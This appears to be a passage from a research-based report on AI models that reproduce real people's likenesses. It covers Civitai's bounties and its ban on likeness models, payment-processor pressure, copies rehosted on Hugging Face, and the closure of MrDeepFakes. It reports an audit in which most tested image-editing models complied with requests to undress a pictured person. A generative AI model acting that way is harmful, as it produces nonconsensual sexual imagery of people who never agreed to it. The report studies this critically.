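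Civitai could enforce such a rule on pictures that passed through its own systems. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML, the company whose computers ran Civitai's online image generator, had put a filter on every picture the tool produced. A Civitai community manager called the filter very conservative and expected it to block some safe images.

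Neither company could do this to a downloaded model. If someone used one to make a nude at home, the picture never reached Civitai's filter or moderators, and the company could learn of it only if someone posted it.

Labeling models as sexual doesn't solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues found that 88.4% of the images marked as sexual on Civitai came from models without a sexual label. That figure includes images of fictional people, but a model of a real person can also generate nudes without having that label.

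### How many likeness models there were

Three research teams counted the likeness models on Civitai before the company banned them in May 2025.

| Study | Data up to | What the team counted | Likeness models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Models that Civitai's data marked as depicting a real person | 13,516 of 87,042 models (15.5%) |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
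| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Adapters that Civitai's data marked "person of interest" | 33,804 of 221,304 adapters (15.3%) |

The last two counts are close, although they use different labels. All three counts would miss a likeness model that nobody had labelled. The number of likeness models grew about two and a half times in thirteen months, but their share of the site hardly changed because Civitai was growing just as fast. Much of the rest was anime and other fictional characters.

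Hawkins and colleagues first collected the public data attached to every model with the "Celebrity" tag. These models had about 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of roughly 430 each. The tag covered a wide range of people. More than a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers there. That was too few to count as a celebrity even on MrDeepFakes, which required more than 100,000. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them.

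For the second stage, the researchers examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, excluding those with very few downloads. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 depicted real people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and models of women received 98% of the group's Civitai downloads. The 96% figure does not describe all 34,439 "Celebrity" models.

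Flux was especially popular for likenesses. In December 2024, four months after its release, 44.3% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. The sample excluded models with fewer than 250 downloads, so the share among all new Flux adapters may have been different. But only 11% of the Stable Diffusion models that the researchers took from Civitai depicted real people, so Flux, the better base model, seems to have particularly attracted people who wanted likenesses.

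Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test how convincing or how sexual the results were. The models' tags are only a partial guide to sexual content. "Sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models, while 77 models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). Uploaders had good reason to avoid the last two tags, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. One nevertheless wrote that he had trained his model of an adult performer on a sexual dataset, which biased its pictures toward sexual content.

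Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify the people in the likeness models by using three language models to interpret the names, and arrived at 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. This method works only for people with a public record, so it cannot show how many women without one were targeted.

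The site hosting these models was also becoming more sexual. Wagner and Cetinic examined data on 40.6 million images and found that the share Civitai rated as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This probably overstates the share that was pornographic, because elsewhere in the paper they count everything above the mildest rating, and the next rating up includes revealing clothes and light gore. The rise is still large, and in late 2024 sexual adapters were among the most popular downloads in the collection that included these likeness models.

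### What uploaders gained

Civitai had its own virtual currency, Buzz, which users could buy at about 1,000 per dollar and use to tip creators. Users could also vote for models to appear in the site's online generator, and Civitai ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Wagner and Cetinic argue that these features encouraged people to upload whatever attracted the most attention.

The figures from Wei and colleagues support that argument for sexual models but not for models of real people. Sexual models averaged 3,843 downloads, against 1,156 for other models, and received nearly twice as much in tips. Models of real people averaged 582 downloads, against 1,539 for the rest, and received about a seventh as much in tips.

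Creators also earned little from tips. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned almost 1.5 million Buzz, roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Some creators may have earned more elsewhere, since Civitai let them link to sites where fans could pay them. But half of the uploaders had shared only one "Celebrity" model, which suggests they did it as a hobby rather than for income.

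Status may have mattered more to the regulars. Wei and colleagues found that creators who shared sexual or real-person content tended to be more central in Civitai's follower network. This is hard to interpret, because people who upload a lot of anything usually gain followers. The leaderboard is clearer evidence that Civitai encouraged likeness models, since the company chose to rank people for making them.

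### Paid requests

In autumn 2023, Civitai introduced bounties, which let users pay others to make models or pictures. Requesters described what they wanted, added example pictures and offered Buzz. Other users submitted entries, and the requester rewarded the best. Most requests were for LoRA adapters, which could be reused and shared.

404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* soon found a bounty for a private person with no significant online presence. Another was for Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who said that people had been misusing her image for years. "I am very afraid of what this can become," she told 404 Media, adding that she didn't know what she could do about it.

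For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 bounty requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. The latest version of the study counts 323 requests for deepfakes. Of these, 24 were explicit, meaning that Civitai had given at least one of the example pictures an adult rating.

That number is probably too low. The researchers used a language model to find possible deepfake requests, then checked each one by hand. The model would not process very explicit pictures, so for requests with adult-rated examples it processed only the title and description. It would have missed a request that identified the woman only through her picture. Some of the other 299 requests may also have been for models for making nudes, because a man who wanted one could illustrate his request with ordinary portraits.

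Civitai displayed a notice on some requests that involved a real person's likeness. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but on only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones, where it was presumably needed most. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the explicit requests runs from about 39% to 76%, entirely below 85.6%. But the exact size of the gap is uncertain with so few explicit requests, and a few missed or misclassified ones could change it considerably.

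During the study period Civitai banned explicit depictions of real people, but it did not restrict non-explicit deepfakes until 2025. Ghosh and colleagues found that explicit requests kept appearing despite the ban. The site's size does not easily excuse this, because even a small staff could probably have read every request. The study's requests averaged about ten a day, and fewer than one a day asked for a real person. The true number was higher, since the researchers could not count requests Civitai had already deleted, but probably still manageable.

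Four requesters claimed that the person they wanted depicted was themselves or their spouse. One of them made the claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of his request. He said the woman in the example pictures was his wife. Civitai gave the people depicted no way to confirm such a claim, so other users had to take the requester's word for it or refuse to help.

### The defence of likeness models

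Civitai and its users had a reasonable case for allowing these models. Someone can use a model of an actor to make a parody, a film poster or a flattering portrait. Even 404 Media, which investigated the site for years, wrote in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that such models "only produce sexual content if people choose to use them that way". When Civitai started removing models and images under its 2023 policy, one user protested, "There is something called fan art." The company also offered to remove a person's likeness at their request.

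Most of the pictures of real people posted on Civitai were not sexual. In the data from Wei and colleagues, the site had marked 9.7% of the pictures made with models of actresses as sexual. But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people for part of that period, so users had a reason not to post them, and the posted pictures do not reliably show what people made at home.

Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Fourteen of the 100 were of adult performers. This choice of subjects also fits badly with the idea that the models were mostly fan art, since male actors and singers have many fans too. It does not prove that any given download led to a nude, because a mostly male audience might also prefer to make innocent pictures of women.

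More direct evidence comes from 4chan, where people post fake nudes and share the models for making them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that nearly all of the shared models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The mix of base models was also similar for the shared adapters and the fake nudes, which suggests that people were using the adapters to make the nudes.

The fan art argument also leaves out consent. The programmers who wrote face-swapping software could say they did not know whose face a user would choose, but the creator of a likeness model has already chosen one person and collected her photographs, and her name is often in the title. He could ask her, or Civitai could require him to show that he had. That would be impractical for most fan art of film stars, and some harmless models would disappear. But Civitai's own policy recognised a right to one's likeness,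 and it is odd to respect that right only after the woman objects.

Civitai also presented itself as a host. The *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* from Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, records Civitai's explanation that it develops no models of its own and so has no training data to clean. That was a fair answer to a question about training data, but it is less persuasive as a general defence because Civitai also ran the bounties and the leaderboard.

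Civitai banned models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues report that it blocked 400 attempts to upload such models and removed another five to ten a month. They found no models for making photorealistic pictures of minors. However, Wagner and Cetinic found terms for sexualised minors, mostly from anime, in the training captions of about 5.6% of the popular models whose captions they could read. Civitai showed that a host can ban a model for what it is designed to produce, but it chose not to do so when the people depicted were adults.

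Removal on request helped a woman only if she knew that a model of her existed. By the time she found it, hundreds of people might have downloaded it, and deleting Civitai's copy did not delete theirs. As Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user wrote that he had just spent an hour "downloading all the celebrities" in case the company removed them. In April 2024 Civitai introduced a storage feature called Vault and promised that "even if your favorite resource is deleted from Civitai you retain access". In the published version of their article, Gorwa and Veale say that Vault seemed designed to resist moderation. It would also have let users keep harmless models that their creators had withdrawn.

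The company's early treatment of people who complained was also discouraging. When the artist known as SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation. His complaint was about his art, not his face, but Civitai published the email, so anyone considering a removal request could have read it.

Later studies counted deleted models that were still available. Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 models that their creators advertised for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual, and found that 12% were still available through an archive after being banned from the original site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 63% of the models shared on 4chan had been deleted at the source at least once but could still be downloaded. Neither figure measures what happened after a woman asked for a removal.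 The first covers few models of real people, and the second comes from a community that deliberately looks for copies. Many of the deletions also probably followed Civitai's general ban in 2025. But a copy works just as well whatever the reason for the deletion, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that hosts focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

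## April to July 2025: Payment companies, Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

From its launch in 2022, Civitai let people upload AI models of real people as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. It dropped that policy over about a month in spring 2025, while trying to keep its ability to accept card payments. Users saved some of the deleted models and put copies on Hugging Face, a much larger host.

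### From hiding likeness models to banning them

In April, Civitai tightened its rules to satisfy payment processors, the companies that handle a site's card payments under rules that Visa and Mastercard partly set. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, bodily excretions, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. It also made likeness models harder to find and stopped people earning money from them on the site, but did not yet ban them.

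The processor left anyway. Civitai told users in a notice dated May 20, *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), that card payments would stop that Friday. They stopped a day early, on Thursday, May 22, when the processor pulled out without warning.

Also on May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and even images with the mildest ratings. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

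### Why Civitai gave way

Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the work that week. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as regulatory compliance rather than as a response to ethical concerns.

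Pressure from payment companies explains the ban better than the new laws do. The American law gave platforms another year before they had to remove anything on request, so it cannot explain a deadline that week. Neither law required Civitai to delete a fully clothed likeness of Harrison Ford. The American law concerns intimate images, and Hawkins and colleagues describe the European law as requiring watermarks or similar identifiers on synthetic media. The laws may still have made payment companies more nervous about models of real people.

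Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, told LA Weekly that the processor that left did not want to support sites that allow "AI-generated explicit content", whoever the content showed. Maier said Civitai would look for a processor specialising in high-risk businesses "rather than remove that category". Civitai kept most of its pornography but banned depictions of real people, because the specialist processors required the ban before they would continue talks.

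Press criticism had achieved much less. In 2023, on the day 404 Media published an investigation of the site, Civitai began blocking requests to its online generator that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. When the company whose computers ran the generator added its own filter, Civitai told users it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day. The likeness models stayed available for download throughout. The reporting may have worried the payment companies, but outsiders cannot check because Civitai never named its processor.

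### How a payment processor gets its leverage

A website that wants to accept cards normally needs a contract with a processor, which can end the contract if the business looks too risky. The processor does not have to identify an illegal picture first. The site then loses card income from everything it sells, including material nobody objected to. Under notice and takedown, by contrast, a site that receives a valid report has to remove only the reported file.

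Civitai sold memberships and Buzz, its virtual currency, through card payments. It warned creators that their June earnings would probably fall, because it paid them from a pool based on the previous month's revenue. Likeness models brought in little by comparison, judging by the tips their creators received, so Civitai had a strong financial reason to ban them.

Cryptocurrency weakened the processor's position, because customers can send it to a site without a card company's approval, and a site that can survive without cards can refuse some of a processor's demands. Civitai planned to accept the major cryptocurrencies within days and direct transfers from American bank accounts a week later. Before the cut-off, it also urged users to buy Buzz in bulk and take out annual memberships, and it said it had enough money to last for months.

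Civitai still wanted card payments back, presumably because many casual customers would not bother with cryptocurrency. It kept the rules that its old processor had first prompted, hoping to attract another. When some users asked why it did not reverse the rules, since they had failed to keep the old processor, Civitai replied that this would "immediately close the door" to card payments in future.

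Civitai took about five months to restore card payments. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's account of its moderation that year, reports that they returned in October through a service called Civitai Green, with Stripe as the processor. Civitai credited the controls it could show its partners, which by then included software to detect celebrities and other real people. It said that adding the content categories processors wanted in April took hours with its new tools, but would have taken weeks of engineering under its old system.

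In May 2025 Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow likeness models to return. Civitai does not appear to have introduced such a scheme, and its ban was apparently still in force in late 2026.

### What Civitai removed and what it left

404 Media reported in July 2025, using Wagner and Cetinic's data, that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models. The two researchers had counted far fewer in January, but people were adding models quickly. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone.

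The removal hurt people who used these models for pornography, at least for a while. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes a Telegram channel for synthetic intimate imagery where users urged one another to download what they could but found many models already gone. One prolific maker complained that the removals had really affected them. A member of a project to archive the site said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

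Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reported in February 2026, citing MIT Technology Review, that old paid requests for deepfakes and the responses to them were still on Civitai. Since 86% of those requests involved LoRA adapters, a response could be a working model of someone's likeness and not just a picture.

As worded, the ban on likenesses also did not cover tools that depict no specific person, although anyone could use such a tool together with a likeness model. One such tool, an adapter advertised for nudifying, was among the thirty most downloaded in Wagner and Cetinic's January 2025 data, with 363,060 downloads.

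The ban is also harder to enforce when a model depicts a private person. Software can check a new upload against known faces and names, but it has nothing to check a model of somebody's classmate against. Maiberg doubted that any automated system could detect such models.

### Tensor.Art follows

Many of Civitai's users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival site that let them import models directly from Civitai. In July, Tensor.Art announced that it was "temporarily" restricting sexual content and anything based on real celebrities, and it switched off the import feature. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (Maiberg, 2025) quotes the company blaming "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities". Tensor.Art also said that the import feature had drawn it into the controversy over real people on Civitai.

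The models' new host therefore came under payment pressure within two months. Tensor.Art was clearly reluctant to hide the content, and told users it was looking for compliant ways to restore it.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models for uses ranging from translation to medical research, and had never been a major source of likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues found about 200 there in their December 2024 sample, compared with almost 1,900 on Civitai. By July 2025, 404 Media had identified more than 5,000 likeness models on Hugging Face that had come from Civitai.

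Members of the archiving project had downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face under generic names, so neither users nor moderators would find a model of an actress by searching Hugging Face for her name. The project's users could find the copy of a Civitai model through a separate public search tool.

A reporter identified the copies by their file hashes. A file hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's contents, so renaming a file leaves its hash unchanged, but altering even one character inside the file produces a different hash. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of hashes for likeness models from Civitai. When the hash of a file on Hugging Face matched one on the list, the reporter knew that it was the same model, without running it or making a picture of anyone.

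The method misses models that people had altered or retrained, and any that were not on the list, so 5,000 is a minimum. It is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The share that survived somewhere must be higher, because people also kept models on their own computers and shared them privately. But beginners could no longer browse tens of thousands of likeness models by name on Civitai, and the copies on Hugging Face were harder to find.

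### What Hugging Face's policy covered

Hugging Face named consent as a core value when it rewrote its content policy in 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explained that this included how "people's identities and expressions are represented". The wording has since become narrower, as shown by the versions quoted by Hawkins and colleagues and in *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from the policy archive ConductAtlas.

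| Version | Sexual content | Other content about real people |
|---|---|---|
| The one Hawkins and colleagues read | Banned without the explicit consent of the people shown | Banned if "published without the explicit consent of the people represented" |
| Dated April 10, 2025 | Banned if "created without explicit consent" | Banned if it violates someone's privacy, for instance by publishing a home address |

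Hawkins and colleagues concluded that every likeness model they found on Hugging Face probably broke the site's policy, since none of the descriptions mentioned consent. In July, 404 Media was less sure that the policy covered such models. They probably disagreed because they had read different texts. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces the privacy and sexual content clauses, which contain no general rule about consent.

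The printed date is not fully reliable, because the 2026 text still carries it but includes a duty that Hugging Face seems to have added in late 2025. However, the news site Transformer was already quoting the narrower wording on sexual content in July 2025. So Hugging Face had apparently dropped its clearest rule against likeness models by the time the copies from Civitai became news. Nothing suggests it did so to make room for them, but the change still left Hugging Face with much the same gap that Civitai had just closed, since a model with innocent sample pictures might not count as sexual content.

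Hugging Face had not applied the broader rule consistently either. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that a co-founder removed a model imitating Xi Jinping because impersonation without consent broke the site's terms, but models imitating Joe Biden stayed up.

### Whether Hugging Face acted

Many of the copies broke even the narrower policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose file names showed they were for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One had been available for almost five months and produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager.

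Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed, and on July 24, 2025 reported that the company had removed some of them. Several others stayed up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders, although one of them mentioned the archiving project in their profile. A spokesperson asked people to report anything that broke the rules. There is no public sign that the company later reviewed the rest of the 5,000 models, which it could have found using the reporter's method.

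Relying on reports is particularly awkward on Hugging Face because reporting a model or dataset opens a public discussion about it, according to the company's *Moderation*. In *Ethical issue(s)*, the user jessthebp reported a dataset of posts from the social network Bluesky under the old consent clause. One reply was "cringe", and others argued that the posts were public anyway. A woman who reports a model of herself this way risks mockery and more downloads, though she can also email the company.

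Hugging Face responded more firmly to a regulator. eSafety, Australia's online safety agency, warned it that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual abuse material. In late 2025 Hugging Face changed its terms to require anyone who uploads a model to take steps to reduce the risk that it will be used to make such material or terrorist propaganda. If Hugging Face fails to enforce them, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The change does not protect adults depicted in synthetic intimate images, but it shows that Hugging Face will place duties on uploaders when a regulator can fine it.

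A year after the copies appeared, Hugging Face was still doing little to check what ran on its own computers. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces, small apps on Hugging Face that let visitors use a model in a web browser. The researchers used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the results for explicit content, and none checked users' requests. The researchers then gave the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces a plain request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

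They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only error messages. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, almost always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so few involved celebrities. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, but the figure could also be too high. Users who got an error message may have reworded their requests and tried again, and each version would have counted. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

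In August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those able to make such images. Hugging Face could run a similar system. By then, the French high commissioner for children had referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police unit that handles reports of illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

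Hugging Face seems to treat other risks the same way. In November 2026, after Nvidia's purchase of the company, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others with their safeguards stripped out.

### Payment companies as regulators

404 Media described payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online, and many people who dislike deepfakes also dislike that arrangement. These companies are unelected and negotiate their terms in private. Civitai's users never learned which company had demanded what, so they had no one to appeal to. The same was true of the women whose likenesses the models reproduced, who might have wanted a say in the new rules.

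Payment companies also restrict lawful work. Several of the categories that Civitai banned in April, such as hypnosis, involve no real person and no obvious victim. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a site where performers sell adult material, blamed payment processors for its ban on some content about furries, fans of animal characters with human traits. The processors had classed some of it as simulated bestiality, which most furries condemn. The same changes banned content featuring alcohol or cannabis. When the card companies cut ties with Pornhub in 2020, they also hurt performers who had done nothing wrong.

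The best defense of payment pressure is that it worked where criticism had not. Journalists had spent almost two years showing how people used Civitai's likeness models, and Civitai had responded by adding filters to its own generator. It removed the models within weeks of its payment trouble. The company responsible had acted to protect its own business, but that hardly mattered to a woman whose likeness was on the site.

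That reply is right about the result, but the result does not make payment companies good regulators. Neither Civitai's old processor nor the specialists used consent as the test. The old processor objected to AI pornography in general, and the specialists' demand covered respectful portraits as well as models for making nudes. A company that objects to whatever looks risky will sometimes get real abuse removed, but it will also get harmless fetish content removed, and it could stop objecting to likeness models once they no longer look risky. Payment companies could answer part of this objection, and keep their leverage, by publishing their rules and letting sites appeal.

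Payment processors also had more leverage over some platforms than others. Civitai and Tensor.Art depended on hobbyists who paid by card for image generation, so processors could threaten most of their income. Hugging Face, which Transformer valued at more than $4.5 billion in 2025, had large companies among its users and investors and probably had much less to fear from a processor that objected to a few thousand free downloads.

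## 2025: Whether the closure of MrDeepFakes reduced sharing elsewhere

MrDeepFakes, the largest site for finished deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, the same month that Civitai deleted its models of real people. It had been the community's main home since Reddit banned r/deepfakes in 2018. On May 4, visitors found a shutdown notice in place of its videos and forums. The operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch the site.

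Six days earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such imagery. Henry Ajder, who co-wrote Deeptrace's 2019 survey of deepfakes, called the closure "a moment to celebrate" in CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. He expected the users to move elsewhere, probably to less mainstream services such as Telegram, but doubted that the replacement would be "as big and as prominent".

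### Why the site closed

404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported the closure but did not identify which service had cut the site off, or why, and later reporting has not settled either question. The service may have been a company that stored the site's files, which would explain the lost data. It was probably not a card processor, because MrDeepFakes paid its video makers in cryptocurrency, according to Patriquin.

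The new law may have been the reason. A provider could have read about the House vote and decided that the site was too risky to keep as a customer. The operators had themselves responded to proposed legislation before, blocking British visitors in April 2024 after the UK government proposed to criminalise making sexual deepfakes. But the president had not yet signed the bill, and the operators' notice did not mention it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) as suggesting a connection, but NPR only reports the two events in the same article.

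The journalists investigating the site have a competing explanation. CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) reported that MrDeepFakes closed after reporters contacted David Do, a hospital pharmacist near Toronto, about his role in running it. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative group that worked on the story with CBC and two Danish outlets, wrote that the closure "seems related to our investigation" because it came soon after reporters contacted Do. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because CBC had already been emailing Do for several weeks without an answer, and Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old in Toronto.

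Both explanations could be true, or the operators may have closed the site themselves and blamed a provider. If they really lost their data, the loss may matter more than the provider's withdrawal. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms survived similar withdrawals because its operators still had their data.

### What happened to the man whom journalists named

CBC published Do's name on May 7, three days after the notice appeared, and called him a key person behind the site. Do has since admitted founding MrDeepFakes but says he sold it "several years ago" to someone he did not previously know, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch politicians demand extradition of Canadian deepfake boss* (2025).

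CBC News' *GTA pharmacist allegedly behind deepfake porn site now on leave* (2025) followed on May 13, and by August DutchNews.nl reported that the hospital had sacked him. By then, Dutch police had received 20 complaints from celebrities, members of parliament and mayors. Prosecutors had opened an investigation, and three parties wanted Canada to extradite him. Making sexual deepfakes and posting them online carries a two-year prison sentence in the Netherlands but was not a specific offence in Canada, which would probably complicate an extradition. Prosecutors were also investigating a 73-year-old Dutchman suspected of making several of the videos.

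The Ontario College of Pharmacists, Do's professional regulator, has also brought a case against him. In *Hearing 4539 for Do, David*, it alleges that he operated the site, posted to it, or both, between January 2018 and May 2025. As of July 2026, the college had not announced a hearing date.

Anyone else who posted deepfakes under a false name could have read this news and worried. So in the spring of 2025 people had at least three reasons to stop: a new federal crime, the loss of the main site and the public naming of its alleged operator.

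### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for signs that people did stop. They collected weekly counts from November 2024 to the end of September 2025 on three other sites. One was the Adult Requests board on the anonymous forum 4chan. They call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a forum for fakes of people who meet some standard of fame. Website B lets uploaders label their posts, and the researchers tracked the labels "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

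Simply comparing the counts before and after would mislead, because a whole site can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the event. (The name has nothing to do with synthetic images.) They built it from other sexual categories on the same site, such as forums for ordinary pornography, by taking a weighted average:

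expected posts in a week = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wⱼYⱼ

Each Y is the number of posts in one comparison category that week, and each w is that category's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest Y. A program chooses the weights that make the estimate follow the deepfake category as closely as possible before the event. The researchers then keep the weights fixed and compare the estimate with the actual number of posts in the deepfake category after the event.

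In an invented example, the program gives one category a weight of 0.75 and another 0.25. If they receive 1,000 and 3,000 posts in a later week, the expected number for the deepfake category is (0.75 × 1,000) + (0.25 × 3,000) = 1,500. If it actually receives 2,000, the gap is 500 posts.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the House vote on April 28 and the closure a week later as one event, which left 23 weeks to measure after it.

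### The placebo test

A gap could also appear by chance, and the usual formulas for statistical error don't apply with only one deepfake category per calculation. The researchers therefore ran a placebo test, in which they treated each comparison category in turn as if it had been the target of the event, built a synthetic control for it and measured how far the two diverged. They scored each category by dividing the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. A high score means that the control fitted well until the event and badly afterwards.

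They then ranked all the scores. The p-value is the deepfake category's rank divided by the number of categories ranked, including the deepfake category. The smallest possible p-value with N categories is therefore 1/N, when the deepfake category ranks first. Website A had 27 usable categories, so its p-value could not go below 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan there were only ten, so the minimum was 0.100.

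| Site and category | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
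| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The 4chan result could not have met that threshold, because Adult Requests had a one in ten chance of ranking first even if the closure had no effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro generously count the result as significant because its p-value was the lowest this test could produce. The 4chan gap is by far the largest in the table, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the gaps on Website A.

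### How large the increases were

Website A's gap of 737.1 posts a week adds up to about 16,950 posts over 23 weeks, more than a fifth of all posts in that forum during the year of the study. Its typical weekly gap was about nine times as large after the event as before. This is the study's best evidence, because the forum exists for fakes of real people and has rules about what people can post.

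The 4chan figure counts every post on the board, including replies, and the average thread had almost twelve posts. If that average also held for the extra posts, they came from about 280 threads a week. The researchers read the opening text of 1,000 threads and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate imagery. At that rate, the extra threads would include about 240 requests a week. Most of the requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

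Website B's increase is the hardest to interpret. Its "AI-generated" label covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who don't exist. The site had also introduced the label only recently, so some of the growth may come from more uploaders using it. The "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like somebody else, is much closer to the subject, and posts under it did not change significantly. Posts under "Celebrities" fell, but not significantly, and some uploaders may have started avoiding that label. The three results can't be added together because one post can carry several labels.

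4chan was also offline from April 14 to April 25, just before the House vote. The outage affected the comparison boards too, so the synthetic control accounts for some of the disruption. It cannot account for requests that people saved up during the outage, or for users of the request board returning sooner than users of the comparison boards.

### Growth that started in March

The more serious problem is that the increase on Website A began before either part of the event. Posts started to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, when MrDeepFakes was still running.

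Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked this by moving the start date to March 16, the deadline for websites to assess their risks from illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap over the longer 29-week period was 762.7 posts, slightly more than with the original start date. They take this as a sign that the main result is robust.

The second calculation still shows growth, but it weakens the link to the vote and the closure. If the growth had started only on April 28, adding six earlier weeks without growth should have lowered the average to about 585, but the average rose. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the second used new weights, but the simplest reading is that Website A was already growing quickly by the time MrDeepFakes closed.

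People could have moved to Website A early because they expected trouble elsewhere. The Senate had already passed the bill, and Website A was a sensible choice for anyone worried about the law, since it appears to ignore removal requests and its hosting records point to Belize. The researchers suggest that such anticipation, or the British deadline, may have caused the move. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these two causes, or separate the effect of the House vote from that of the closure, so their claim that the Act's passage "caused" the increase on Website B is too strong.

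### Displacement or better tools

The researchers' main explanation for the increases is displacement, in which an activity restricted in one place moves to others. They counted posts and did not follow individual people from MrDeepFakes to the other sites, so they have no direct evidence that anyone moved.

Displaced uploaders probably do not account for all of Website A's additional contributors. Over the 23 weeks, Website A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than its synthetic control predicted, but only 1,880 accounts had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Even if all of them had moved to Website A, hundreds of the additional contributors would remain unexplained. The comparison is rough, because "newly active" means only that someone had not posted for two months, and people who used to watch on MrDeepFakes may have started posting after it closed.

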